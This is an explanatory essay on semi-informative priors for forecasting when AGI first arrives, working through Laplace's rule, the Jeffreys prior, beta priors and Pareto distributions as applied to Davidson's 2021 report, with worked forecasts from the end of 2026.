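# Semi-informative priors for when AI will arrive: Laplace-style and Jeffreys-style forecasts of a first event

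## The question, the terms and where these priors come from

A semi-informative prior is a probability distribution over the date at which something will happen for the first time. It suits cases where people have tried for years without success and nobody knows how much work remains. The forecaster needs to know how long people have been trying, or how much effort they have put in, and needs a rough estimate, from comparable cases, of how often such attempts succeed. The result is a probability for each future year.

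The best-known example concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI). Tom Davidson worked out the method in detail in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that most people take as the start of AI research. Each year this person learns how much effort went into the field, measured in researchers' working years and computing power, and that nobody has yet built AGI. They learn nothing about what programs people have written or what those programs can do. Davidson asks what probability this person should assign, at the start of 2021, to AGI arriving by any given year.

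Davidson defines AGI as a computer program, or a collection of programs, that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. Each program in a collection can be narrow, as long as together they cover these tasks. Because of the cost limit, a system that matched people at a thousand times their wages would not qualify.

Little of the reasoning is specific to AI. Davidson thinks the same approach could in principle give a starting point for questions such as when the United States might stop being the strongest power. It applies only when the forecaster is deeply unsure how hard or how likely the event is, and when the event has no deadline. It is therefore a poor fit for the next British general election, which has a deadline, and for any project with many close precedents that all took about the same time.

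### The vocabulary, with a die

Suppose someone rolls a fair die until the first six. Each roll is a trial, meaning one unit of time or effort that might produce the event. For AGI, a trial might be a calendar year or a 1% increase in computing power. The arrival time is the number of the roll that gives the six. A prior is a probability distribution held before taking given evidence into account. Because the die is fair, anyone can write down the prior for the arrival time before the first roll.

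| Roll | Chance, before any rolling, that the first six comes on this roll | Chance of a six on this roll, given none so far | Chance of still having no six after this roll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| 2 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 69.4% |
| 3 | 11.6% | 16.7% | 57.9% |
| 4 | 9.6% | 16.7% | 48.2% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 16.7% | 16.2% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 16.7% | 2.6% |

The third column is the hazard, the chance that the event happens in the next unit of time given that it has not happened yet. The last column, when plotted, is the survival curve. The mode, or most likely arrival time, is roll 1, because a first six on any later roll also requires every earlier roll to miss. The median is roll 4, where the chance of having seen a six passes 50%. The mean, or probability-weighted average, is 6.

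The second and third columns give different probabilities, which people easily confuse when the event is AGI. Before the first roll, the chance that the first six will come on roll 10 is 3.2%, but after nine rolls without a six, it is 16.7%. Likewise, someone in 1956 should have given a lower probability to AGI arriving in 2030 than someone should give on New Year's Day 2030 if there is still no AGI, because the person in 1956 had to allow for AGI arriving earlier. Davidson's published figures are of the second kind. His "probability of AGI by 2036" means the probability by the end of 2036 given no AGI by the end of 2020. As he says in a footnote, this is strictly a posterior, a distribution already updated on some evidence. He calls it a prior because it has not yet been updated on the rest of the evidence about AI.

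A fair die has a known, constant hazard, but nobody knows the hazard for AGI. Suppose the roller hides the die, which is equally likely to be an ordinary one or one with 600 faces, only one of them a six. The chance of a six on the first roll is now about 8.4%. After twenty failures, the die is very unlikely to be the ordinary one, and the chance of a six on the next roll is down to about 0.6%, even though the die hasn't changed. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated explainer, makes the same distinction for AGI between the fixed chance of success per trial and the forecaster's current estimate of it, which falls as trials fail.

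Hiding the die also makes a very long wait much more likely. The chance of still having no six after 100 rolls is about one in 80 million with an ordinary die and 42% with the hidden die. A distribution has a heavy tail when it declines slowly at late dates, leaving much probability on very long waits. The priors in Davidson's report have heavy tails because he spreads his uncertainty over every possible chance per trial, including values very near zero, whereas the example has only two dice.

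### Uninformative, semi-informative, all things considered

Statisticians call a prior uninformative when they intend it to express no view about the subject. The two best-known uninformative priors for a trial that can succeed or fail both give the first trial a 50% chance of success, since someone in total ignorance has no reason to think either outcome more likely. Applied to 1956, this means a 50% chance of AGI within the first year of the field. Davidson rejects that, and it is hard to defend, because the researchers at Dartmouth knew that very ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year.

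He keeps the method but replaces the 50% with a much lower number, which he picks by looking at comparable cases. The resulting prior is semi-informative because the forecaster puts back some general knowledge of how research tends to go, but nothing about how AI research in particular is going.

The companion post that Open Philanthropy published alongside the report uses "all things considered" in two senses. Near the top, Davidson warns that his framework does not attempt to give all-things-considered probabilities, meaning ones that reflect everything a person might know, including what current AI systems can do. A later table gives the same label to two rows that average Davidson's own models. His headline figures are all-things-considered only in this second sense, so someone who wants a complete view has to start from them and adjust up or down.

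### What counts as evidence

The isolated person settles what a forecaster may use. Davidson lets in the following:

- In 1956 a serious academic field began with the explicit aim of building AGI.
- Science and engineering have produced many high-impact technologies over the last few centuries, and the number of researchers has grown exponentially since around 1950.
- Most relevant experts regard AGI as feasible in principle. It is also an ambitious goal, and reaching it would probably have a massive effect on society.
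- The forecaster may use past and projected figures for the years, researchers and computing power that go into AI.
- Some intuitions about shape are allowed. It would be unreasonable, from this position, to make 2050–60 ten times as likely as 2060–70, or to be as hopeful about the 501st year of effort after 500 failures as about the 51st after 50.

He excludes all information about the achievements and methods of AI research. He does not allow even the modest claim that AGI could not arrive before 2023 because the best systems of 2021 were still some way off. He also excludes guesses at what fraction of the way the field has come, estimates of how much computing AGI would take, comparisons between AI systems and the brain, AI researchers' forecasts, and arguments from physical limits or theorems in computer science.

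Davidson calls this the "outside view", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for judging a case by others like it. The inside view works through the steps that this particular project still has to take, but the list of steps may be wrong. Davidson concedes that the outside view leaves out how close the field is to its goal and how fast it is moving, which some people consider the most important evidence.

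The line between permitted and excluded evidence is slightly blurred. Davidson allows expert opinion that AGI is possible but excludes expert opinion about when it will come, although both presumably rest on much the same knowledge. He also crosses the line in the versions of his model that count computing power. Models that begin with a quarter of the weight in his central estimate base the computation AGI might need on the amount in a human lifetime, or in the whole evolution of animals with nervous systems. For a related borrowing, he admits that the step is "not strictly allowed" and suggests imagining that the isolated person knows this one extra result. These exceptions matter because the versions that count computing power give his highest central figure for AGI by 2036, 15%, against 4% when he counts only calendar years.

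### From the sunrise to AGI

The mathematics began with Laplace's question of how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He first presented the material in a lecture at the École Normale in 1795 and later published it in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, which appeared in French in 1814 and in English in 1902. He dated the start of recorded history to five thousand years ago, or 1,826,213 days, and calculated odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise again. His reasoning, now known as the rule of succession, assumes that the chance of a sunrise is the same every day but unknown, with all values from zero to one equally likely at the outset.

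The sunrise problem can also be read as a forecast of a first event, a morning without a sunrise. This has not happened on any of 1,826,213 mornings, so Laplace's rule gives it a 1 in 1,826,215 chance of happening tomorrow.

Laplace contrasted his method with that of the naturalist Buffon, who halved the probability that the sun would fail to rise after each sunrise. After ten sunrises, Buffon's probability would be one in 1,024 and Laplace's one in twelve. Laplace added that the odds of another sunrise are "incomparably greater" for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. From the start, then, his rule was for someone who knows the record of past trials but not the mechanism behind them, which is the position Davidson gives his isolated forecaster.

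The Jeffreys prior, named after the British statistician Harold Jeffreys, is another way to express ignorance. It puts more weight than Laplace's prior on chances close to zero and close to one, on the idea that many events are either almost certain to happen or almost certain not to. A forecaster who starts from it lowers the estimated chance of success faster as failures accumulate. Davidson describes the difference in terms of imaginary results from before the first real trial. Laplace's prior is equivalent to one success and one failure, and the Jeffreys prior to half a success and half a failure. His model calls these imaginary successes "virtual successes". He believes the idea of virtual observations goes back to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap.

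An early application to AI came from Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. They tried to forecast when people would have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI needs, rather than when AGI itself would arrive. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New Paper*, quotes their description of this as the point when AI "will start taxiing to the runway". This change of target is sensible for events with obvious forerunners, and Davidson recommends it for cases like the settlement of Mars, which we can already see will not happen next year. Fallenstein and Mennen argued for a Pareto distribution, which is heavy-tailed, and Davidson notes that their version is the limit of Laplace's rule as the length of each trial approaches zero. Fallenstein and Mennen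 also concluded that a Pareto distribution justifies much more emphasis on short-term strategies than a bell curve with the same median.

Davidson's report followed in March 2021. He started from Laplace's rule, found its implications for AGI unbelievable, and generalised it into a family of models with adjustable inputs. The most important input is the first-trial probability, the chance of success that the forecaster gives to the first trial.

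Davidson's central estimate was about 8% for AGI by the end of 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%. For 2100 it was 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%. He chose 2036 to make his estimate easier to compare with that of Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, who had written in 2016 that he put more than 10% on transformative AI within twenty years. The 8% is a weighted average over several models, with some weight on AGI being impossible. Davidson got the ends of each range by setting several inputs low together or high together, so they are not statistical limits, and he considers both quite extreme. The figures are degrees of belief, and he expects other people to reach different ones with the same framework.

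These figures also date from 2021. Each further year without AGI adds a failure to the record and leaves one less year before 2036. When Davidson reran his model assuming that AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central figure for 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%. The calculations below start from the end of 2026 and assume that no existing system meets his definition of AGI, which gives 70 failed years since 1956, compared with Davidson's 64. If that assumption is wrong, AGI has already arrived and there is no arrival time left to forecast.

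## Calculating the forecast with Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior

Applied to AGI, Laplace's rule treats the 70 years since 1956 as failed trials, each with the same unknown chance p of success, and assumes that all values of p were equally likely at the outset. The constant chance isn't meant literally, since researchers build on earlier work, and Davidson calls it unrealistic. But it keeps the arithmetic short enough to do by hand.

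### Laplace's rule

For a given value of p, one year fails with probability 1 − p, so n years in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A run of 70 failures would have a 1 in 1,600 chance if p were 10%, and about a 1 in 2 chance if p were 1%. Seventy failures are therefore strong evidence against 10% but hardly any evidence against 1%.

Bayes' rule, the standard recipe for revising probabilities on evidence, multiplies the starting weight on each value of p by the probability that this value gave to what happened, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. Laplace's starting weights are all equal, so after n failures the density of p is

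(n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ.

The factor n + 1 does the rescaling, because the area under (1 − p)ⁿ between zero and one is 1/(n + 1).

For any given p, the next m years all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. Averaging this over the revised density gives the chance of no success in m more trials:

(n + 1) ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp = (n + 1)/(n + 1 + m).

With m = 1, the chance of another failure is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). This is the rule of succession when there have been no successes so far.

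Davidson made this calculation as of the start of 2021, with 64 failed years behind him and 16 to go until the end of 2036. The chance of no AGI in that time is 65/81, or 80%, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20%. (His printed product runs one factor too far, to 81/82, but still comes to about 0.8.)

At the end of 2026 there are 70 failures and ten years left. The chance of no AGI by the end of 2036 is 71/81, so the chance of AGI by then is 12.3%. The chance for 2027 alone is 1 in 72, or 1.4%. The median wait is the m that makes (n + 1)/(n + 1 + m) equal to one half, so m = n + 1. This is 71 years, which puts the median at the end of 2097. Most of the fall from 20% to 12% comes from the shorter window. With the old record of 64 failures and ten years to go, the chance would be 13.3%, and the six extra failures lower it by one percentage point.

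The English mathematician Augustus De Morgan expressed the formula as odds in 1847 (quoted in Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023, *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*). In his terms, the odds against AGI by 2036 are 71 to 10. He regarded such odds as a minimum for the pattern continuing, because people usually have other reasons to expect it to continue. If he was right, a 12% chance of AGI by then is closer to an upper limit than to a best guess. Davidson reaches much the same conclusion, but because the rule starts by giving AGI a 50% chance in the first year.

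After n confirmations of a scientific law, Laplace's rule gives the law only an even chance of surviving n + 1 more tests. Harold Jeffreys objected that this median "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". A uniform prior on p gives no weight to p being exactly zero, which implies that an exception is certain to occur eventually. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed fixing this by putting half the starting weight on the law holding without exception.

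For AGI, the corresponding law is that it never arrives. Under the formulas given by Wagenmakers and colleagues, seventy years of failure raise the probability of this law from 1/2 to 71/72 and lower the probability of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%. I would not read this as evidence that AGI is impossible. The calculation compares the law only with Laplace's uniform prior, which makes success likely in the first few years and so fits the record very badly.

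### Virtual successes and the beta prior

Laplace's uniform distribution belongs to a family called the beta distributions, whose densities are proportional to

pᵛ⁻¹(1 − p)ᶠ⁻¹.

Here v is the number of virtual successes and f the number of virtual failures, which are imaginary results the forecaster starts with. Both must be above zero but don't have to be whole numbers. Setting v = f = 1 makes the density flat, which is Laplace's case. The family is convenient because a real failure multiplies the density by 1 − p, which adds one to f.

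The average of p under a beta distribution is v/(v + f), the share of successes among all the results, real or imaginary. Before any real trial this is the first-trial probability. Write it as 1/N, so that v + f = vN. After n failures the chance of success on the next trial is v/(vN + n), or

1/(N + n/v).

Davidson prefers this form because it splits the estimated difficulty of the task into two parts. N is the forecaster's initial estimate in 1956, and n/v is the amount that failures have added since. Laplace's rule sets N = 2 and v = 1, so after 70 years nearly all the estimated difficulty comes from the failures. With N = 300, Davidson's central value for calendar years, and one virtual success, the chance for 2027 is 1/(300 + 70), or 0.27%, and most of the estimated difficulty comes from the initial estimate.

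When v = 1, the chance of no success in m more trials is almost as simple as Laplace's:

(N + n − 1)/(N + n − 1 + m).

For N = 300, the probability of no AGI in the ten years to 2036 is 369/379, which leaves 2.6% for AGI. By the same formula, when v = 1, observing one failure has the same effect as starting at 1 in N + 1 instead of 1 in N. Someone who began at 1 in 10 and has seen ten failures therefore has the same distribution as someone who began at 1 in 20 and has seen none, and both will update identically from then on.

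The second parameter is v, the number of virtual successes, rather than the total number of virtual results, because fixing the total makes a pessimist become more pessimistic too quickly. In Davidson's example, two forecasters each start with 20 virtual results. After ten failures, the one whose first-trial probability is 1/2 moves to 1/3. The other moves from 1/500 to 1/750, even though ten failures should not surprise someone who expected 500. If both instead start with ten virtual successes, the first still moves from 1/2 to 1/3, but the second moves only from 1/500 to 1/501.

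As v grows without limit, n/v approaches zero and failures no longer change the forecast, just as past rolls don't change the odds for a die with a known number of faces. Davidson rejects this for AGI because a chance of 1 in 300 a year might be reasonable at the outset but would be hard to defend after 10,000 years of failed effort.

### The Jeffreys prior

A flat distribution over p seems neutral only when beliefs are stated in terms of p. The same beliefs can be stated in terms of 1/p, the average number of years AGI would take with an annual chance of p. Laplace's prior then puts a 50% probability on an average of less than two years and 99% on less than a century. A forecaster could just as well claim ignorance by treating every average wait up to 1,000 years as equally likely, which would put roughly 10% on less than a century.

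Jeffreys looked for a rule for choosing a prior that leads to the same beliefs whichever quantity the forecaster starts from. Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2008) describe his rule in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*. It makes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how well an experiment can be expected to distinguish a parameter's value from nearby values. They remark that Jeffreys offered little motivation for the choice besides its invariance to the starting quantity.

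For a single trial the calculation takes a few lines. Let x be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The logarithm of the probability of the result is

x log p + (1 − x) log(1 − p).

Differentiate twice with respect to p and change the sign:

x/p² + (1 − x)/(1 − p)².

The average value of x is p, so the average of this expression is

1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/(p(1 − p)).

A fixed number of trials multiplies the information by that number, which changes nothing about the shape of the prior. Taking the square root, and dividing by π so that the total probability is one, gives

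1/(π√(p(1 − p))).

The Jeffreys prior is the beta distribution with half a virtual success and half a virtual failure. Coding theorists use both this rule and Laplace's. Ollivier (2015), in *Laplace's rule of succession in information geometry*, calls Laplace's the "add-one" rule and the Jeffreys version "add-one-half", after the amount each adds to the counts of successes and failures.

The curve is U-shaped. It puts 6.4% of its weight on values of p below 1%, where Laplace's prior puts 1%, and 2% on values below one in a thousand, where Laplace's puts 0.1%. Those small values survive 70 failures best, so the Jeffreys forecast ends up lower. With N = 2 and v = 0.5, the chance for 2027 is 1/(2 + 140), or 0.7%, half of Laplace's figure. For the ten years to 2036, multiply the yearly chances of failure:

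141/142 × 143/144 × … × 159/160 = 0.936.

That leaves 6.4% for AGI by 2036. The same calculation from the start of 2021 gives about 10.5%, against Laplace's 20%.

The median is 211 years away, in 2237, or about three times the elapsed 70 years. A close approximation explains the three. When failures dominate the forecast, the chance of no success in m more trials is roughly

(n/(n + m))ᵛ.

With v = 1, this reaches one half when the total time has doubled, so the remaining wait equals the time already spent. With v = 0.5, the expression is a square root and reaches one half only when the total time has quadrupled, so the remaining wait is three times the time already spent.

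Under the Jeffreys prior, the median wait is 211 years. Next year's chance is 1 in 142, which is easily misread as a wait of another 142 years, about twice the time elapsed. The average wait would be 142 years if the chance stayed at 1 in 142 forever, and the median would then be just 98 years. The median is longer under the Jeffreys prior because the yearly chance keeps falling as failures accumulate.

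### One record, two Jeffreys priors

Fisher information is an average over all the results an experiment might have produced, so it depends on the plan of the experiment. The Jeffreys prior is calculated from Fisher information and therefore depends on the plan too. The version with half a virtual success applies when the observer decides in advance how many years to watch.

Suppose the observer decides instead to watch until the first success. If success comes on trial y, the logarithm of its probability is

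log p + (y − 1) log(1 − p).

Two differentiations and a change of sign give 1/p² + (y − 1)/(1 − p)². The average number of failures before the first success is (1 − p)/p, so the information is

1/p² + 1/(p(1 − p)) = 1/(p²(1 − p)),

and the prior is proportional to 1/(p√(1 − p)). *The Bayesian Way* (2025), a statistics textbook, derives the general case of waiting for r successes, which leads to a prior of the same shape. *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation* (2008) gets there from the one-trial result. The quick way is to multiply the information in one trial by the expected number of trials, which is 1/p.

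This second prior cannot produce a forecast for an event that has not happened yet. The area under 1/p between 0.001 and 0.01 equals the area between 0.01 and 0.1, and each further tenfold step towards zero adds the same amount again. The total is infinite, so the prior is improper, meaning that no rescaling can turn it into a probability distribution. An improper prior is often harmless because data can make the updated distribution proper, and here a single success would do so by multiplying the density by p. But n failures multiply the density by (1 − p)ⁿ, which reduces it at large values of p and leaves it almost unchanged near zero, so the total stays infinite. Whether there have been 70 failures or 70,000, the calculation gives no median and no probability for next year.

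This is awkward because "watch until it happens" fairly describes how most people follow AGI. The two observers have also seen the same data. Many Bayesians accept the likelihood principle, which holds that the data should affect conclusions only through the probability of what happened under each value of p. That probability is (1 − p)⁷⁰ for both observers.

In a 1973 passage quoted in *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018), the statisticians George Box and George Tiao wrote that getting different inferences from different sampling rules is "much less surprising than the claim that they ought to agree". *Modification of Bayesian Updating where Continuous Parameters have Differing Relationships* (2013) gives their view some numerical support. It compares the two designs by how closely the probabilities they yield match the frequencies in repeated experiments, and finds that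 each design does much better with its own Jeffreys prior than with the other's. This is a reasonable defence when an experiment has finished, but it helps less with AGI, because an observer waiting for the first success has to give a forecast before the experiment ends.

Suppose the observer plans to watch until the first success but give up after at most T years. The expected number of trials then cannot exceed T, which limits the prior's weight near zero enough to make it proper. But the prior's shape now depends on T, so, oddly, two people with the same record of failures would forecast differently if one had planned to give up in 2050 and the other in 2150.

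*Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) notes that statisticians choose the Jeffreys prior for its mathematical properties, not because it expresses anyone's real beliefs about which values are more likely. When people apply the Jeffreys prior to AGI, as Davidson does in his comparisons, they mean the version for a fixed number of trials. That version works, and half a virtual success may be a good choice, but I don't think the name is a reason to treat it as the correct way to represent ignorance.

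### Years, months or decades

Neither Laplace's rule nor the fixed-number Jeffreys prior specifies the length of a trial, yet the forecast depends on it. If ten years contain k trials, Laplace's rule puts the chance of at least one success in the first ten years at k/(k + 1). Davidson applies this to AGI as of 1956. The chance of AGI in the first decade is 83% with two-year trials, 91% with one-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. The Jeffreys prior has the same defect, giving 75%, 82% and 95% for those trial lengths. Its invariance doesn't help, because it covers only changes in how the forecaster describes p for a given trial, and changing the trial length changes the experiment.

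The choice of trial length matters less as the record grows. From the end of 2026, Laplace's rule gives an 11.1% chance of AGI by 2036 with ten-year trials, 12.3% with one-year trials and 12.5% with one-month trials. The choice therefore barely affects today's forecast from Laplace's rule, but the prior cannot express pure ignorance, because it changes with trial length.

Davidson's remedy is to fix the chance of success over a stated period and work backwards to the first-trial probability, 1/N. Suppose the forecaster chooses 10% for the first 20 years, with one virtual success. Yearly trials then need N = 181, and monthly trials need N = 2,161. After 70 years of failure, the chance of no AGI in the next ten years is 250/260 by the yearly count and 3,000/3,120 by the monthly count, both equal to about 96.2%.

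That remedy requires an opinion about the first 20 years. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) sought one that does not. In their example, two seismologists have watched a region for ten years and recorded no earthquake. Ada treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3. Byron treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, about 52%. They disagree because they started with different beliefs without noticing. Under Ada's prior, the probability that the first decade would be quiet was 1/2, while under Byron's it was 1/11.

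Sevilla and Erdil do away with trials. They assume that events arrive at a steady but unknown rate λ, measured in events per year, so that the chance of none in t years is e^(−λt). Then they ask for a prior on λ that stays the same when someone converts years into months. If f is the density of the prior, a change of unit by a factor c requires c·f(cλ) = f(λ), and the only densities that satisfy this for every c are proportional to 1/λ. After S events in T years, this prior gives the next t years a chance of

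(1 + t/T)⁻ˢ

of passing without an event.

Setting S = 0 in the formula gives 1 for every t, which implies that an event that has never happened would never happen, however short the record. The prior causes this by putting infinite weight near zero, which is also why the watch-until-success Jeffreys prior fails. The two priors are practically the same when p is small, because 1/(p√(1 − p)) is then close to 1/p.

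So Sevilla and Erdil add one virtual success when none has occurred, which changes the formula to

1/(1 + t/T) = T/(T + t).

They offer two arguments for adding exactly one. If Laplace's rule divides the past into ever finer trials, its forecast approaches this formula, an idea they credit to Eric Neyman. The other argument uses a very restricted form of Solomonoff induction, a theoretical scheme for prediction that favours hypotheses with short computer programs. They consider only programs that print k zeros and then ones for ever. A natural way of coding k gives each program a weight of about 1/k², and after a long run of zeros the chance of a further run follows the same formula. (J. Richard Gott's argument from age alone leads to it as well.)

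For AGI, the time-invariant rule gives a probability of 10/80, or 12.5%, by 2036, and a median arrival 70 years away. It removes the dependence on units and otherwise leaves Laplace's forecast unchanged. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that the added success makes low rates unlikely by assumption, so the rule is a poor guide when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. Adding the success only when S = 0 is also inconsistent, because a century with no earthquakes and a century with one would yield the same forecast. They therefore recommend adding it in every case. They expect their rule and Laplace's to agree closely after three or more successes, but there are none when forecasting a first event.

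### Continuous time and the Pareto distribution

The added success has a natural place in a wider family. The continuous counterpart of the beta prior is the gamma prior on the rate, with density proportional to

λᵃ⁻¹e^(−bλ).

Here a plays the part of the virtual successes and b is a number of virtual years without one. To find the chance that nothing happens for t years, average e^(−λt) over this density. Multiplying by e^(−λt) replaces b with b + t in the exponent, and the area under λᵃ⁻¹e^(−bλ) is proportional to 1/bᵃ, so the answer is the ratio of two such areas:

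(b/(b + t))ᵃ.

This is the survival curve, written with no reference to trials. Each year that passes without the event adds one to b. After T failed years the chance of lasting another t is therefore

((b + T)/(b + T + t))ᵃ,

and the hazard, expressed as a rate per year, is a/(b + T). Choose a = v and b = vN, and the hazard becomes 1/(N + T/v), the same expression that the beta prior gave for the next trial.

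With b = 0, the forecaster adds no virtual years to the record. The survival curve is then (T/(T + t))ᵃ, so the total time follows a Pareto distribution starting at T. Setting a = 1 gives the time-invariant rule. Fallenstein and Mennen connected Laplace's rule to the Pareto distribution this way in their 2013 paper, treating the rate of an exponential waiting time as unknown. They supported the choice with two further arguments, from dimensional analysis and from the theory of stable distributions, which keep their shape when independent copies are added together.

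Davidson reports, from simulations, that a Pareto distribution cut into yearly steps is identical to one of his beta-based forecasts. Algebraically, the two match exactly only with one virtual success, though they are very close for other values. With half a virtual success (a = 0.5), the Pareto formula gives a 6.5% chance of AGI by 2036 and the yearly Jeffreys calculation gives 6.4%.

A Pareto distribution has no fixed timescale, so with a = 1, twenty years of failure imply a 50% chance of success in the next twenty, and thirty years imply a 50% chance in the next thirty. That may be reasonable after many years, when the length of the record is the main reason for doubt. Davidson objects to it near the start, because one year of failure in 1956 would have implied a 50% chance of AGI in the second year. The parameter b avoids this by adding virtual years of failure to the record. With b =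 300, the hazard hardly changes in the first few decades, and the curve comes close to a Pareto distribution only after the real failures far outnumber the virtual ones, which is still a long way off at T = 70.

### The forecasts compared, and how to choose v

All the figures below start from the end of 2026, after 70 years of failure. The last two rows use the central first-trial probability of 1/300 for calendar years, to show how much a low starting probability matters compared with the choice of v.

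| Method | First-trial probability | v | AGI in 2027 | AGI by end of 2036 | AGI by end of 2100 | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, yearly trials | 1/2 | 1 | 1.4% | 12% | 51% | 71 years |
| Time-invariant rule | none needed | 1 | 1.4% | 12.5% | 51% | 70 years |
| Jeffreys, fixed number of yearly trials | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.7% | 6.4% | 30% | 211 years |
| Jeffreys, watching until first success | undefined | 0 | no answer | no answer | no answer | no answer |
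| Beta prior | 1/300 | 1 | 0.27% | 2.6% | 17% | 369 years |
| Beta prior | 1/300 | 0.5 | 0.23% | 2.2% | 14% | 658 years |

Halving v roughly halves the chance of AGI by 2036 if the starting probability is 1/2, but lowers it by less than half a percentage point if the starting probability is 1/300. A forecaster who never expected quick success learns little from 70 failures, so the speed of learning has little effect on the forecast.

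Davidson suggests choosing v by looking at how it changes a forecast and asking whether the change seems reasonable. For a forecaster who starts with a 1 in 100 chance per year, he shows the chance for the following year after 50 failures and after 100.

| Virtual successes | At the start | After 50 failures | After 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/100 | 1/600 | 1/1,100 |
| 0.5 | 1/100 | 1/200 | 1/300 |
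| 1 | 1/100 | 1/150 | 1/200 |
| 2 | 1/100 | 1/125 | 1/150 |
| 10 | 1/100 | 1/105 | 1/110 |

He thinks the estimate in the top row falls far too much. If the yearly chance were 1%, fifty failures in a row would happen about 60% of the time, which is too mild a surprise to cut the estimate to a sixth of its initial value. Such a drop would suit someone who believed from the outset that AGI was either very easy or extremely hard. He thinks the estimate in the bottom row falls too little, since a hundred failures would happen only 37% of the time at 1% a year and should lower the estimate by more than a tenth. That row would suit someone with many close precedents that were all about equally difficult. He finds one virtual success the most reasonable, followed by 0.5, and would be surprised if many people wanted values far outside the range from 0.5 to 2.

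The comparable cases can also help set v, the number of virtual successes. If AGI clearly resembles one class of projects, and those projects all took similar amounts of effort, the forecaster has reason to be confident about p and should use more virtual successes. Fewer are appropriate if AGI loosely resembles several classes that differ widely from one another. Davidson also gives some weight to the shape of the prior. He thinks p is more likely to lie between zero and 1 in 10,000 than between 1 and 2 in 10,000. This requires the density to rise towards zero, which rules out any v above 1. Setting v = 1 also has a practical advantage, because a first-trial probability of 1/N then means an even chance of success within the first N − 1 trials. Anyone can therefore convert the probability into a median and check whether they believe it.

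These are appeals to intuition, and Sevilla and Erdil, who otherwise favor the approach when comparable cases are available, say they would like a more rigorous treatment of this choice. For now, I would run the forecast with both 0.5 and 1. I would also adjust the first-trial probability to make the comparison fairer, because a lower v reduces the chance of success over the early decades, and forecasters often have an opinion about that chance. With v = 1 and a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of AGI within the first hundred years of effort is 50%. With v = 0.5 and a first-trial probability of about 1/50, it is similar, at 56%. From the end of 2026, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.6% in the first forecast and 4.9% in the second, a negligible difference. But their medians are 169 and 283 years away, so anyone who quotes a median from one of these models should also give v.

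## Why the most likely year is the next one and the median is far later

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success and 70 years of failure, the forecast makes 2027 the most likely year for AGI to arrive, with a probability of only 0.27%. The median arrival year is 2395, which is 369 years away.

### The mode

Suppose the chance of success is p every year, and count years from now. AGI first arrives in year k if the k − 1 years before it all fail and year k succeeds, which has probability

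p(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹.

The probability for year k + 1 has one more factor of 1 − p than the probability for year k, so it is smaller for every p between zero and one. A forecaster who doesn't know p averages these probabilities over all possible values of p, and year k + 1 still has the smaller average, whatever weights the forecaster uses. The next year is therefore the most likely under Laplace's prior, the Jeffreys prior or any other prior on p, whether someone makes the forecast in 1956 or in 2500.

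Davidson gives two reasons for the decline. A later trial takes place only if all the earlier ones fail, and those failures also lower the forecaster's estimate of p. In the example, the two reasons matter about equally. AGI can first arrive in 2028 only if it doesn't arrive in 2027, which has a probability of 369/370, and the hazard then falls from 1/370 to 1/371. With half a virtual success, the lower estimate of p would account for about twice as much of the decline as the need for earlier trials to fail. If p were known, the whole decline would come from the need for earlier trials to fail.

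| Year | Chance that AGI first arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.270% | 0.27% |
| 2028 | 0.269% | 0.54% |
| 2036 | 0.258% | 2.6% |
| 2100 | 0.188% | 17% |
| 2395 | 0.068% | 50% |

The decline is slow at first. By the median, a single year has a quarter of the chance that 2027 has.

The proof uses no information about AI, only the assumption that the chance is the same every year. A forecaster who started at 1 in 10,000 and expected AGI to take millennia would also find that 2027 is the most likely year, so the mode is not evidence that AGI is near.

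The mode's position at the next year is also very fragile. For 2028 to overtake 2027, the hazard would only have to rise from 1 in 370 to slightly more than 1 in 369. Suppose the hazard starts at 1 in 370 and grows by 1% of itself each year because researchers build on earlier work. The chance of AGI by 2036 rises only from 2.7% to 2.8%, but the mode moves about 130 years into the future, when the hazard has grown to equal its own growth rate of 1% a year. Models in which AGI requires several steps also have a later mode.

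### The median and the mean

Even if p were known, the median would come well after the mode. If p were 1 in 370 a year, the mode would be next year, the median 256 years away and the mean 370 years away. Uncertainty about p spreads the distribution out further. In every row of the table below, the first-trial probability is set so that next year's chance is 1 in 370, so the rows differ only in how sure the forecaster is about p.

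| Forecaster's knowledge of p | AGI by end of 2036 | Median wait | Chance of waiting over 1,000 years | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 2.7% | 256 years | 7% | 370 years |
| Two virtual successes | 2.7% | 306 years | 18% | 739 years |
| One virtual success | 2.6% | 369 years | 27% | infinite |
| Half a virtual success | 2.6% | 553 years | 39% | infinite |

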